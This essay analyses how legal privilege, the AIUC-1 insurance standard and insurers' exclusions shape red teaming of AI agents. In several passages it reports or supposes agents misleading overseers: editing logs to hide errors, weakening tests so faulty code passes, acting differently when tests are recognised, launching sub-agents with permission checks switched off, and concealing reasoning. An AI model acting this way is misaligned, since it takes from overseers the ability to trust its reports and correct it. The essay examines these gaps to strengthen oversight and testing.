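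OpenAI's first response addressed training as well as visible behaviour. It said it would revise how it collected feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it would do less for users who stay satisfied with bad advice because they never learn it was bad.

The same weakness matters when an overseer gives the approval. If a reviewer rewards a coding agent for reporting success but can't check every report, training may favour reports that the reviewer wants to hear over reports that are true. A test built around users in distress would not detect this problem.

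## Red teaming under lawyers' confidentiality

The Raines' lawyers based their most specific point about OpenAI's testing on scores OpenAI had published. A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can also demand unpublished results during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that hires its red team through lawyers hopes to keep the findings out of discovery.

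*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains two rules that a company can rely on to keep red-team findings confidential. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit, though an opponent can sometimes get these documents by showing a substantial need for them.

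Attorney-client privilege doesn't make the underlying facts secret. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a plaintiff can still prove it from the conversations. A company can lose the privilege by showing a red-team report to an outsider. Work-product protection usually survives unless the report reaches an opponent.

### The price of knowing

Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot that, unknown to anyone at the company, sometimes tells people on blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe for them. If a red team finds the fault and writes it down, engineers can repair it. But if the company launches anyway, perhaps because the repair would take months, the report proves that it knew. If the company never tests, no such report exists, but an injured customer can argue that a reasonable company would have tested and that failing to do so was negligent.

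In these invented figures, every serious injury leads to a claim for $5 million.

| What the company does | Chance of an injury | Chance of losing in court | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 10% | 50% | $250,000 |
| Tests and repairs the fault | 2% | 30% | $30,000 |
| Tests, leaves the fault, and the plaintiff gets the report | 10% | 90% | $450,000 |
| Tests, leaves the fault, and the report stays confidential | 10% | 50% | $250,000 |

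If plaintiffs can get the red team's report, testing lowers expected damages only if the company is at least 48% likely to fix what the test finds. A company that doubts it will have the time or money for the fix is legally safer not testing. Confidentiality removes this problem, because a company that tests and never makes the fix is then no worse off than if it had not tested.

Confidentiality also gives companies less reason to repair the faults a test finds. A repair saves the company $420,000 in expected damages if the report can come out, but only $220,000 if it can't, so a $300,000 repair would pay for itself only in the first case. On these figures, confidentiality should lead companies to look for more faults and to leave more of them in place when repairs are expensive.

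A red-team report was used against Meta in court even though the company had held the product back. In the report, dated 6 June 2025, a chatbot failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. According to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, cited these results when he testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. Meta replied that it had halted the release because of the tests. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that the jury thought Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. The case was mostly about those platforms, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the chatbot's scores mattered.

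New Mexico also obtained written warnings about companion chatbots from Meta's safety staff. According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, the state's filings allege that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, let minors use the chatbots anyway. If the allegation is true, the case resembles the third row of the table.

### What law firms sell

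DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes how the global law firm's lawyers question a client's AI system to draw out answers that might break the law. By June 2025 they had tested systems including a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and one organisation's general-purpose assistant. The clients were Fortune 100 and 500 companies, which are among the largest in the US.

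The harms DLA Piper looks for correspond to areas of law. They include deceiving consumers, breaching privacy rules (especially those protecting children), infringing intellectual property and practising medicine without a licence. The white paper also discusses defamation suits against developers, and a quotation on its cover mentions bias. DLA Piper also looks for reputational harm. Its lawyers got clients' chatbots to make political, social and brand-related statements that "could have been headline worthy".

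Lawyers find problems that engineers miss. A slight change in phrasing can turn general information into medical advice or a product claim, and a technical test may not detect the difference. Data scientists often told DLA Piper that a change had not affected a system's safeguards, but the firm then found in testing that it had. Some business teams brought in lawyers as late as possible, hoping that by then nobody would want to stop the project.

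The DLA Piper white paper does not cover AI that deceives its overseers or sabotages its work. The closest it comes is a warning that a model can give a false account of how it reached an answer. DLA Piper treats this as an accuracy problem, though it would matter a great deal to anyone supervising an agent. Red teaming scoped by existing law will tend to have this gap, because a customer can sue over a false price but has no obvious claim when a model misleads its developer.

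These firms advertise confidentiality. In a leaflet for retailers, DLA Piper offers "red teaming protocols under privilege". Luminos.Law, a firm of lawyers and data scientists that has since become part of ZwillGen, also promised to test "under legal privilege", according to ZwillGen (2024). Luminos' *Legal Privilege Manager* software lets a company's lawyers assert privilege over records of AI risks, including red-team records, and moves discussion of possible liabilities out of email and Slack. ITLawCo's *Securing AI with red teaming, legal privilege and governance* describes a fictional company whose red team gets a model to imitate copyrighted material. The law firm warns that knowing this "could also pose a liability if made public".

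Clients that keep their red teaming secret can also lose a legal defence. DLA Piper noted in 2025 that Colorado's AI law offered a defence to companies that discover a violation through red teaming and then correct it. To prove that it did so, a company will probably have to show the court its tests.

### The Capital One report

A court won't necessarily honour the privilege that advertisements for privileged testing promise. Capital One found this out after a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million customers in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to respond to such incidents. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later all three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would provide the same services but take directions from the lawyers and deliver its report to them.

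Capital One's customers sued the bank and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One*, ordered the bank to hand it over. The court applied a two-part test for work product: whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without one. Lawsuits were clearly likely, but the bank could not show that the lawyers' involvement had changed the report. It had also given copies to its board, regulators, auditor and dozens of employees, and had first paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses.

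Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022 to learn how rules like these affect security work. They spoke to forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers who advise companies after a breach. None of the lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer had received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, but now went without one in at least 75%. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

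When lawyers allowed a report, they influenced its wording. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators listed nine improvements and the client made three, a later attack might exploit a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, and the list would then help the next plaintiff.

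The investigators thought this made companies less safe. Technical staff had no document to support budget requests and received complicated advice only orally. Reports were more likely to exist for breaches that reflected well on the victim, so the worst failures were the least documented. Insurers could not learn which defences worked.

Schwarcz and colleagues also suspect that law firms specialising in breaches exaggerate the risk of litigation, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and the emphasis on privilege keeps those firms in charge. Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, but people from several professions, with different interests, described them similarly.

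### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI red teams usually work before anything has gone wrong, so they more closely resemble hackers whom a company pays to attack its network as a precaution. Schwarcz and colleagues found much less distortion in such tests, even though courts rarely shield them from disclosure. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross suffered a breach, it tried to withhold two earlier technology audits. The court treated the audits as normal business, although lawyers had supervised them.

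Lawyers toned down some precautionary tests. They objected to bright red "high-risk" labels, and one told the testers to leave a damning report as a draft. But most interviewees believed that the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk of a report turning up in court. If AI companies reason in the same way, fear of discovery won't stop much testing before launch. The study gives more reason to worry about a company's investigations after its AI has caused harm. Even these needn't stay secret, since Anthropic published its analyses of how its models had attacked real organisations during tests.

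Legal red teaming may get more protection than ordinary security tests. Schwarcz and colleagues thought privilege would probably cover an assessment made solely to help a lawyer decide whether a client was obeying the law. A 2026 ruling on an AI test fits that view. The plaintiffs in a class action accuse Workday, which sells hiring software, of discrimination, and they wanted its tests for bias in a feature called Candidate Skills Match. A 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* records their argument that privilege could cover communications about the data but not the data itself.

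On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday's test data was privileged because the company's attorneys had curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The law firm Houston Harbaugh adds that the ruling covered the testing code and results. Workday had run the tests at its lawyers' direction and limited access to people who needed it for legal advice, whereas Capital One had sent its report to dozens of employees.

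The judge also held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' job applicant records, because its contracts say the customers own those records (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs therefore could not get Workday to hand over its tests or the applicant records they might have used to run their own.

Other courts don't have to follow a magistrate judge's ruling, but companies can still learn from it how to keep a test confidential, by having lawyers choose the data and showing the results to very few people. This arrangement is poorly suited to making a product safer, because the engineers who could fix it may get the findings only second-hand. Investigators in the cybersecurity study compared this to a game of "telephone", in which a message changes as people pass it on.

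### The case for confidential testing

A tester who expects a hostile lawyer to read the report may leave out the worst findings, or word them so cautiously that nobody acts on them. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies need candour to improve their security, but that a frank assessment could become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". The risk may be greater for AI, because a jury can understand a chatbot's failures on child exploitation more easily than a badly configured server.

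This is a good argument for some confidentiality, but the cybersecurity evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Companies kept testing their networks without reliable confidentiality, which suggests that most found testing worthwhile without it. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore opposed a new privilege for precautionary tests. For investigations after a breach, they proposed confidentiality that would not depend on hiring a lawyer, and a duty to disclose specified evidence about the breach.

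Privilege can also hide pressure on researchers to stop investigating. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work to reduce the company's liability. The work concerned teenagers' mental health, not AI. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. A spokesperson called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

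Courts have since disagreed about Meta's documents. In January 2026 a federal judge in California found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about the company's research on young users, according to Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). Business groups asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn the Washington ruling. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for in-house lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The court declined in July, holding only that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

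### What gets tested and who finds out

Lawyers can influence what a red team looks for even without privilege, because a lawyer who helps write the scope will naturally start from things people can sue over. Privilege may add to this, because a test has to serve legal advice to qualify, which gives a company that wants protection a reason to build the test around a legal question. That is fairly easy for bias in hiring, and much harder for whether an agent would hide its mistakes from its supervisors. This is an inference from the rules. The cybersecurity study examined how lawyers affected investigations and reports, and did not compare the scopes of privileged and ordinary AI tests.

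The evidence that confidentiality affects what testers write down and share is stronger, and this effect could matter a lot when many companies rent the same model. Suppose a bank's lawyers commission a test of a coding agent, and the testers find that it edits logs to hide its errors. The developer could fix this for every customer, but sending the developer the report might end the privilege, and the developer could become the bank's opponent in a later lawsuit. A doctrine that lets parties with a common interest share privileged material might help, but the bank's lawyers could not be sure it would apply. They might advise the bank to stop using the agent and say nothing, and every other customer would keep using it.

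## AIUC-1, a test standard written for insurance

An insurer needs to see a company's red-team results before it can set a price, even if the company's lawyers would rather keep them quiet. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025, built its business on that need. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and arranges insurance for companies whose agents meet it. Insurers may have to pay when an insured agent fails, so the standard should show which failures people with money at stake consider worth testing for.

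### From tests to insurance cover

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host has invested in AIUC, founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani compare their plan to the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752. That company had to pay when houses burned down, so it set rules for building them and sent inspectors to check. Insurers have no comparable record of AI accidents, and Dattani thinks AI changes too fast for them to wait for one. AIUC therefore offers them red-team results as "synthetic data" about how an agent is likely to behave.

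In an invented example, a voice agent answers a million calls a year, and tests suggest that it misquotes a price in one call in 20,000, or 50 calls a year. If a fifth of those mistakes lead to claims averaging $2,000, the insurer should expect to pay out $20,000 a year and can charge somewhat more. If the next round of tests finds half as many mistakes, the premium can fall. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's prices would reflect how safe a system is.

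A company that wants insurance first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC compares the agent's safeguards and policies with the standard, and the company fixes the gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent in tests, and an outside auditor accredited by AIUC checks the evidence. Schellman, the first such auditor, says this usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate, which lasts a year if the agent keeps passing quarterly tests.

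Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company under test chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too.

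A large claim would hurt AIUC, but much less than it would hurt the insurer. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC reportedly acts as an agent for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC earns commission on premiums and may earn a bonus when claims are low. If, for example, it had earned $2 million in commission and stood to gain a $500,000 bonus, a $50 million claim would cost the insurer the full amount and AIUC only the bonus. AIUC might also lose the insurer's business, which is probably the stronger incentive. Mindgard, which sells red teaming and so isn't a neutral observer, also notes that AIUC has published no procedure for when an agent fails a quarterly test.

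### Fifty-one requirements and six tests

In July 2026 AIUC sent the full text of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, as a supplement to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. The release, dated 15 July, has 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC has retired two, leaving 51.

| Subject | Active requirements | Of these, third-party tests |
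|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 |
| Security | 10 | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 |
| Society | 2 | 0 |

Most of the 51 requirements call for safeguards, policies or records. Under each one, the standard lists controls that a company "should" or "may" adopt. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 130 controls, half of them optional. Limebear wrote it for ElevenLabs, a company certified under the standard, and describes the safety requirements as reducing the risk of "harmful AI outputs and brand risk".

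The six requirements for third-party tests all call for testing at least every three months.

| Requirement | What testers look for |
|---|---|
| B001, adversarial robustness | Whether hostile inputs work, including hidden instructions, attempts to talk the agent out of its rules, and simulated malicious tool use |
| C010, harmful outputs | Distressed or angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception |
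| C011, out-of-scope outputs | Replies on subjects outside the agent's job, such as politics or healthcare |
| C012, customer-defined risk | Other high-risk outputs on the company's own list of risks |
| D002, hallucinations | False statements that the model makes up |
| D004, tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information, and decisions beyond the agent's scope |

B001 has "third-party" in its title but, unlike the other five requirements, doesn't mention appointing an outsider in its text or controls. AIUC also runs the recurring tests itself. It is independent of the company seeking the certificate, but it wrote the standard and earns commission on the insurance.

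Four of the six tests are mainly about what an agent says. C010 and C011 fit the suspicion about brand risk especially well, since an angry reply or a chatbot's political opinions can attract bad press without doing anyone much harm. Both are also convenient to test. For C010, the standard suggests benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a ready-made collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

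### Which deception C010 covers

C010 lists "deception" without defining it. The best clue is in C003, which calls for safeguards against the same kinds of harmful output. Its controls include content filters that block "deceptive information" along with angry language and offensive content. These filters check what the agent is about to tell somebody, so the text supports reading "deception" as a false statement that misleads a customer.

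It doesn't support the other sense, in which an AI misleads its overseers. If a coding agent switched off failing tests and reported that everything had passed, a content filter wouldn't flag the report. To catch the lie, somebody would have to compare the report with what the agent did. A thorough tester could do this, but C010 doesn't require it.

The release never mentions sabotage or scheming, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. That omission could also affect the other results. An agent built on a model such as Mythos 5.2, which often suspects that it is being tested, might pass its quarterly tests partly because of that suspicion.

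The standard also requires companies to write three response plans, one each for security breaches, outputs that harm customers, and hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. For harmful outputs, it suggests outside help such as lawyers, public-relations staff and insurers. None of the plans specifically covers an agent that exceeds its authority when no attacker is involved.

### Borrowed results on cyberattacks and weapons

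F001 and F002 concern people who misuse an agent for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the only control a company "should" have is the results of the model developer's own tests, and it "may" add filters or monitoring. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind this part of the certificate and the safety part, because documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

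Borrowing these results is a sensible division of labour. It would also work for alignment, but AIUC-1 doesn't use it there. Frontier developers already publish results on lying, covert sabotage and overstepping permissions. AIUC could require companies to obtain those results and explain what they mean for the agent being certified, which would take very little extra work. AIUC-1's requirement for vetting model suppliers, E006, covers data handling, personal data, security and legal compliance. E017, which is optional, calls for a collection of documents about major systems. These might include a system card with alignment results, but the text of E017 doesn't mention alignment.

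A certificate that thousands of buyers might read would be a good place to tell deployers which alignment tests the developer had run.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

On a more favourable reading, AIUC-1 controls what agents can do, which matters more than what they intend. B006 requires safeguards to keep an agent within its authorised scope, and its controls include alerts when the agent tries to exceed that scope. D003 adds lists of approved tools, caps on transactions and a log of every tool call.

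AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company lets its agent use only certain payment tools, up to set limits, and testers then try to get the agent to exceed them. The refund fails regardless of why the agent attempted it. This kind of protection works even if the agent can recognise a test. If the payment software rejects refunds above $200, an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards still can't send $5,000.

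Some AIUC-1 controls would help with behaviour that developers have seen. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had, in very rare cases, launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. One control prevents an agent from silently inheriting extra permissions from the agent that launched it. Another makes logs tamper-evident, so a coding agent couldn't hide what it had done by editing the record. But both controls are on the optional "may" lists, as is human approval for sensitive actions. C009, the requirement for letting users pause or stop an agent, is entirely optional.

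These limits do much less to prevent harm that an agent causes within its permissions. A coding agent, for example, normally needs permission to edit a program's tests. If it weakens them so that a faulty program passes, it has used an approved tool on files it was allowed to change. A tester working through D004 would catch this only if someone had already decided that weakening tests was out of scope.

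C012 offers a way to do that, since a company can add its own risks to the list. If it added "conceals its own mistakes", the tester would have to look for that every quarter. The wording refers to outputs, which include misleading progress reports. But the company has to think of this risk and want to pay for the test. A company worried about customers' complaints is more likely to add failures that customers have complained about.

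### Why AIUC prefers records to reasoning

The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance suggested in several places that banks record an AI model's reasoning, meaning the text it writes while working through a task. AIUC objected, pointing to the draft's own warning that this text may not reflect the steps the model took, so keeping it could give banks "false assurance". Storing it could also expose personal data, trade secrets and legally privileged material.

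AIUC wanted banks to rely on execution records instead. These show what the agent received and retrieved, which tools it called, which permissions it used, what people approved and what happened as a result. In its view, banks could also keep summaries of the model's reasoning but should treat them as unverified.

A bank can check a recorded transfer against the account, but it has nothing as reliable for checking a stated motive. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning makes AIUC's caution more persuasive. Execution records can also reveal some causes. If an agent opened an email with a hidden instruction just before making a strange payment, the record will include the email.

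Banks would lose evidence about failures that involve no attacker. When the UK AI Security Institute's researchers investigated Mythos 5's attacks, they found that it often mistook real targets for part of a simulation. They learned this from its reasoning and could not have learned it from a list of its network commands.

AIUC's argument is strongest against using a model's reasoning to clear it of suspicion, and much weaker against using that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A model's written plan to mislead its supervisor is useful evidence even if its innocent-sounding explanations are worthless. Such a plan would also be awkward for the company in a lawsuit, so the company has a reason to agree with AIUC that is unrelated to accuracy. AIUC-1 does allow for this evidence, since an optional control under E015 includes logging "reasoning traces where available".

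### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and sells agents that handle customer support, sales and scheduling. In February 2026 it became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs announced that its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. It said the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but did not list the categories or give the number of failures.

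The total is a poor measure of how varied the tests were. Mindgard explains that AIUC's scenarios include many versions of the same basic attack, such as a hidden instruction in another language. AIUC also models its scenarios on documented AI failures, so, like Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy, they are biased towards harms that people have already reported.

ElevenLabs' example of an insurable risk is an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with Kvist, the policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice, and hallucinations that cause financial loss. Companies that buy cover name their three to five main risks, and traditional insurers bear the losses. The ElevenLabs announcement gives no limits or exclusions.

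General descriptions of AIUC's insurance list wider coverage. Why You Should Join, a newsletter about startups, adds intellectual-property claims and failed tool actions, with limits of up to $50 million. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 threats. They classed AIUC's product as openly covering 44 threats, more than any other. But they warn that such figures are an upper limit, because they worked from public materials and counted a threat as covered if the marketing language was broad enough to include it. Their list of threats includes "rogue agents", but broad marketing about agent failures would not oblige an insurer to pay for sabotage.

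The comparison below is approximate because ElevenLabs bought its policy five months before the standard's July release and the policy's wording is not public.

| Failure | Named in descriptions of the cover | Third-party test in the July release |
|---|---|---|
| False answer that costs a customer money | Yes, for ElevenLabs | D002 |
| Advice the agent should not give | Yes, for ElevenLabs | C010 and C011 |
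| Leaked data | Yes, for ElevenLabs | Partly, through B001 and D004 |
| Unauthorised or failed action | Yes, for AIUC's wider product | D004 |
| Copyright or trademark infringement | Yes, for AIUC's wider product | None, though A007 requires safeguards |
| Angry or offensive reply | No | C010 |
| Agent misleads its overseers or sabotages its work | No | None |

AIUC-1 closely matches the losses in the ElevenLabs policy, and its three compulsory failure plans also fit them well, as one would expect if insurance claims guided the standard. A customer who loses money over a false answer has suffered a real harm, so this isn't a criticism.

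Concern for reputation among the companies that buy AI agents explains why testers must look for the angry reply every quarter better than expected claims do. Such a reply may badly embarrass a company without giving anyone grounds to claim money. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kvist listed "brand disasters and data leakage" among today's worries. The availability of ready-made tests for offensive language probably also contributed to the requirement.

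AIUC probably knew about the risk of sabotage when it left it out of the standard. Mindgard says that AIUC's founders came from organisations including Anthropic, METR and the Center for AI Safety. Kvist said in the interview that misalignment might show up today as deception or sycophancy, and he also talked about smarter agents committing "Enron levels of fraud". He and Dattani also seem to accept that private insurers can't cover the largest AI disasters.

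The more likely reasons are that few buyers ask for such tests and that insurers would struggle to use the results. An insurer can estimate how often a voice agent will misquote a price, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how often a deployed agent will sabotage its work. Tests that instruct an agent to sabotage its work, such as SHADE-Arena, don't provide one. This gap may not matter much for a phone agent with few permissions, but it matters more for coding agents. AIUC-1 covers these too, and one of its requirements is devoted to the security of the code they write.

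Kvist said he expected AIUC to lose money at first while it collected data to price these risks more precisely, according to TBPN Digest. Claims should gradually improve the estimates for failures that customers notice. An agent that hides its mistakes well will produce few claims, so the data could make it look cheap to insure.

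## Insurers' exclusions and proposals to make developers carry extreme losses

Few companies have insurance written specifically for AI. Most rely on ordinary business policies, and since 2025 many American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from them. An insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to ask how a customer tests it, so these exclusions matter for red teaming as well as for compensation.

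### How insurers can influence testing

An insurer can charge less to customers that test, make testing a condition of cover, send inspectors, or refuse to pay for certain losses. Suppose an insurer expects a company's chatbot to cause $200,000 in claims a year, and knows from past claims that regular red teaming halves that figure. If the testing costs $50,000 and the insurer takes $80,000 off the premium, the company gains $30,000 and the insurer gains $20,000. The insurer will favour tests that reduce claims, which may not be the tests that reduce the most harm.

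To offer that discount, the insurer needs records of past losses, customers whose losses are largely independent of one another, and the means to pay the worst possible loss.

An insurer has to keep more money available when its customers' losses are likely to happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, an insurer covering all of them should expect to pay about $10 million a year, and would pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and one fault hits them together, the insurer usually pays nothing, but about once a century it owes $1 billion. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has to keep $1 billion available.

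The risk that an AI sabotages the systems meant to oversee it meets none of the three requirements for insurance. Insurers have no record of such claims, thousands of companies may run the same model, and the damage could exceed everything the insurer owns. Biology adds a further difficulty because, as NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out, an infection that escapes a laboratory can keep causing harm across borders without any further action by the laboratory.

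The cover that insurers do sell favours what they can measure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several products in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from September. Munich Re, for example, agrees an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the model falls below it. Underwriters also ask for records of bias testing and rules for human oversight, according to Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*

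### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported it | W.R. Berkley | Proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products "incorporating" it |
| 1 January 2026 | Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording | Brought in a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies |
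| April 2026, when *The Information* reported it | State insurance commissioners | Approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage |
| July 2026 | Insurance Services Office | Confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents |

CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, including AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax. Berkley's wording is unusually broad because it covers alleged use of AI. A defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

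AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. Most existing policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. In October the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh has an interest in keeping cover available because it makes money by arranging it.

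CSIS reproduces a grid of 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 squares are marked "Excluded". That count can overstate the lack of cover, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk and would not expect cyber insurance, for example, to pay for a patent claim. The more serious finding is that some of the risks are not covered by any of the eight types.

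An exclusion could increase or reduce testing. A company that has lost its coverage must pay for its own AI failures, so it has more reason to look for the ones it could afford. But no insurer now asks to see its test results, and it has no more reason than before to look for failures that would bankrupt it. Exclusions should therefore encourage testing for wrong prices and leaked data, but do little to encourage testing for disasters. States vary widely in which exclusions they have approved, so researchers could check this by comparing the testing scopes that similar companies write in different states.

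Developers weaken the effect on themselves by limiting their liability to customers in contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual-property claims. This leaves the deployer with most of the risk of a model it can't examine. Third parties who are harmed haven't signed that contract and can still sue OpenAI, which reportedly had no more than $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in October 2025.

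### Four proposals from CSIS

CSIS starts from nine criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of them outright. Two of the failures are that the largest possible loss is too big and that customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, giving it as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

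CSIS argues that AI has no stable average loss by comparing the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot with the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a refund dispute, a fraud by outsiders and a copyright case are different risks that an insurer would price separately, as it does fires and thefts.

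The paper's first proposal, presented as the most urgent, is a database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously in exchange for some legal protection, as pilots do with near misses. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

State and federal officials would form a working group to recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify the resulting gaps in coverage, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Congress would prepare a fund for catastrophic losses, with private insurance paying first, then an industry pool, and the government covering only losses above that. Governments would also license independent organisations to verify AI systems against agreed standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing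 idea, sponsored the paper.

The database would probably help red teams most. If reporting protected a company from lawsuits, its lawyers would have less reason to stop a tester from writing down that an agent had edited its own logs. But mistakes that an agent conceals would never reach a database of incidents, so companies would also have to report the behavior their red teams provoked in tests.

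The catastrophe fund depends on a law that defines an AI catastrophe precisely. CSIS points to Merck's dispute with its insurers after NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017. They disagreed over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and didn't settle until January 2024. An imprecise definition of an AI catastrophe could lead to the same argument on a larger scale.

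### The dispute over insurers as regulators

All of this matters much less if insurers don't make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that they often do, sometimes better than governments. Insurers see many similar claims, lose money when they misjudge a risk, and can change their terms without waiting for a legislature. They can charge careless customers more, advise them on prevention, and turn away those who won't improve.

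This argument has some good historical examples. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of local building law. Weil, a law professor, cites car insurance in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and the insurers fund an institute that rates cars on safety. Weil argues that these ratings stay trustworthy because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong.

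In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) doubted that insurers make their customers safer nearly as often as supporters of the idea believe. An insurer that pays for safety research can't keep the benefit, because rivals can copy its advice and customers who have become safer can switch insurers when their policies end. Close inspection is expensive and annoys customers. Insurers can also profit from dangerous customers if they charge enough. Insurance also makes people less careful, and an insurer's safety demands may offset only some of that carelessness.

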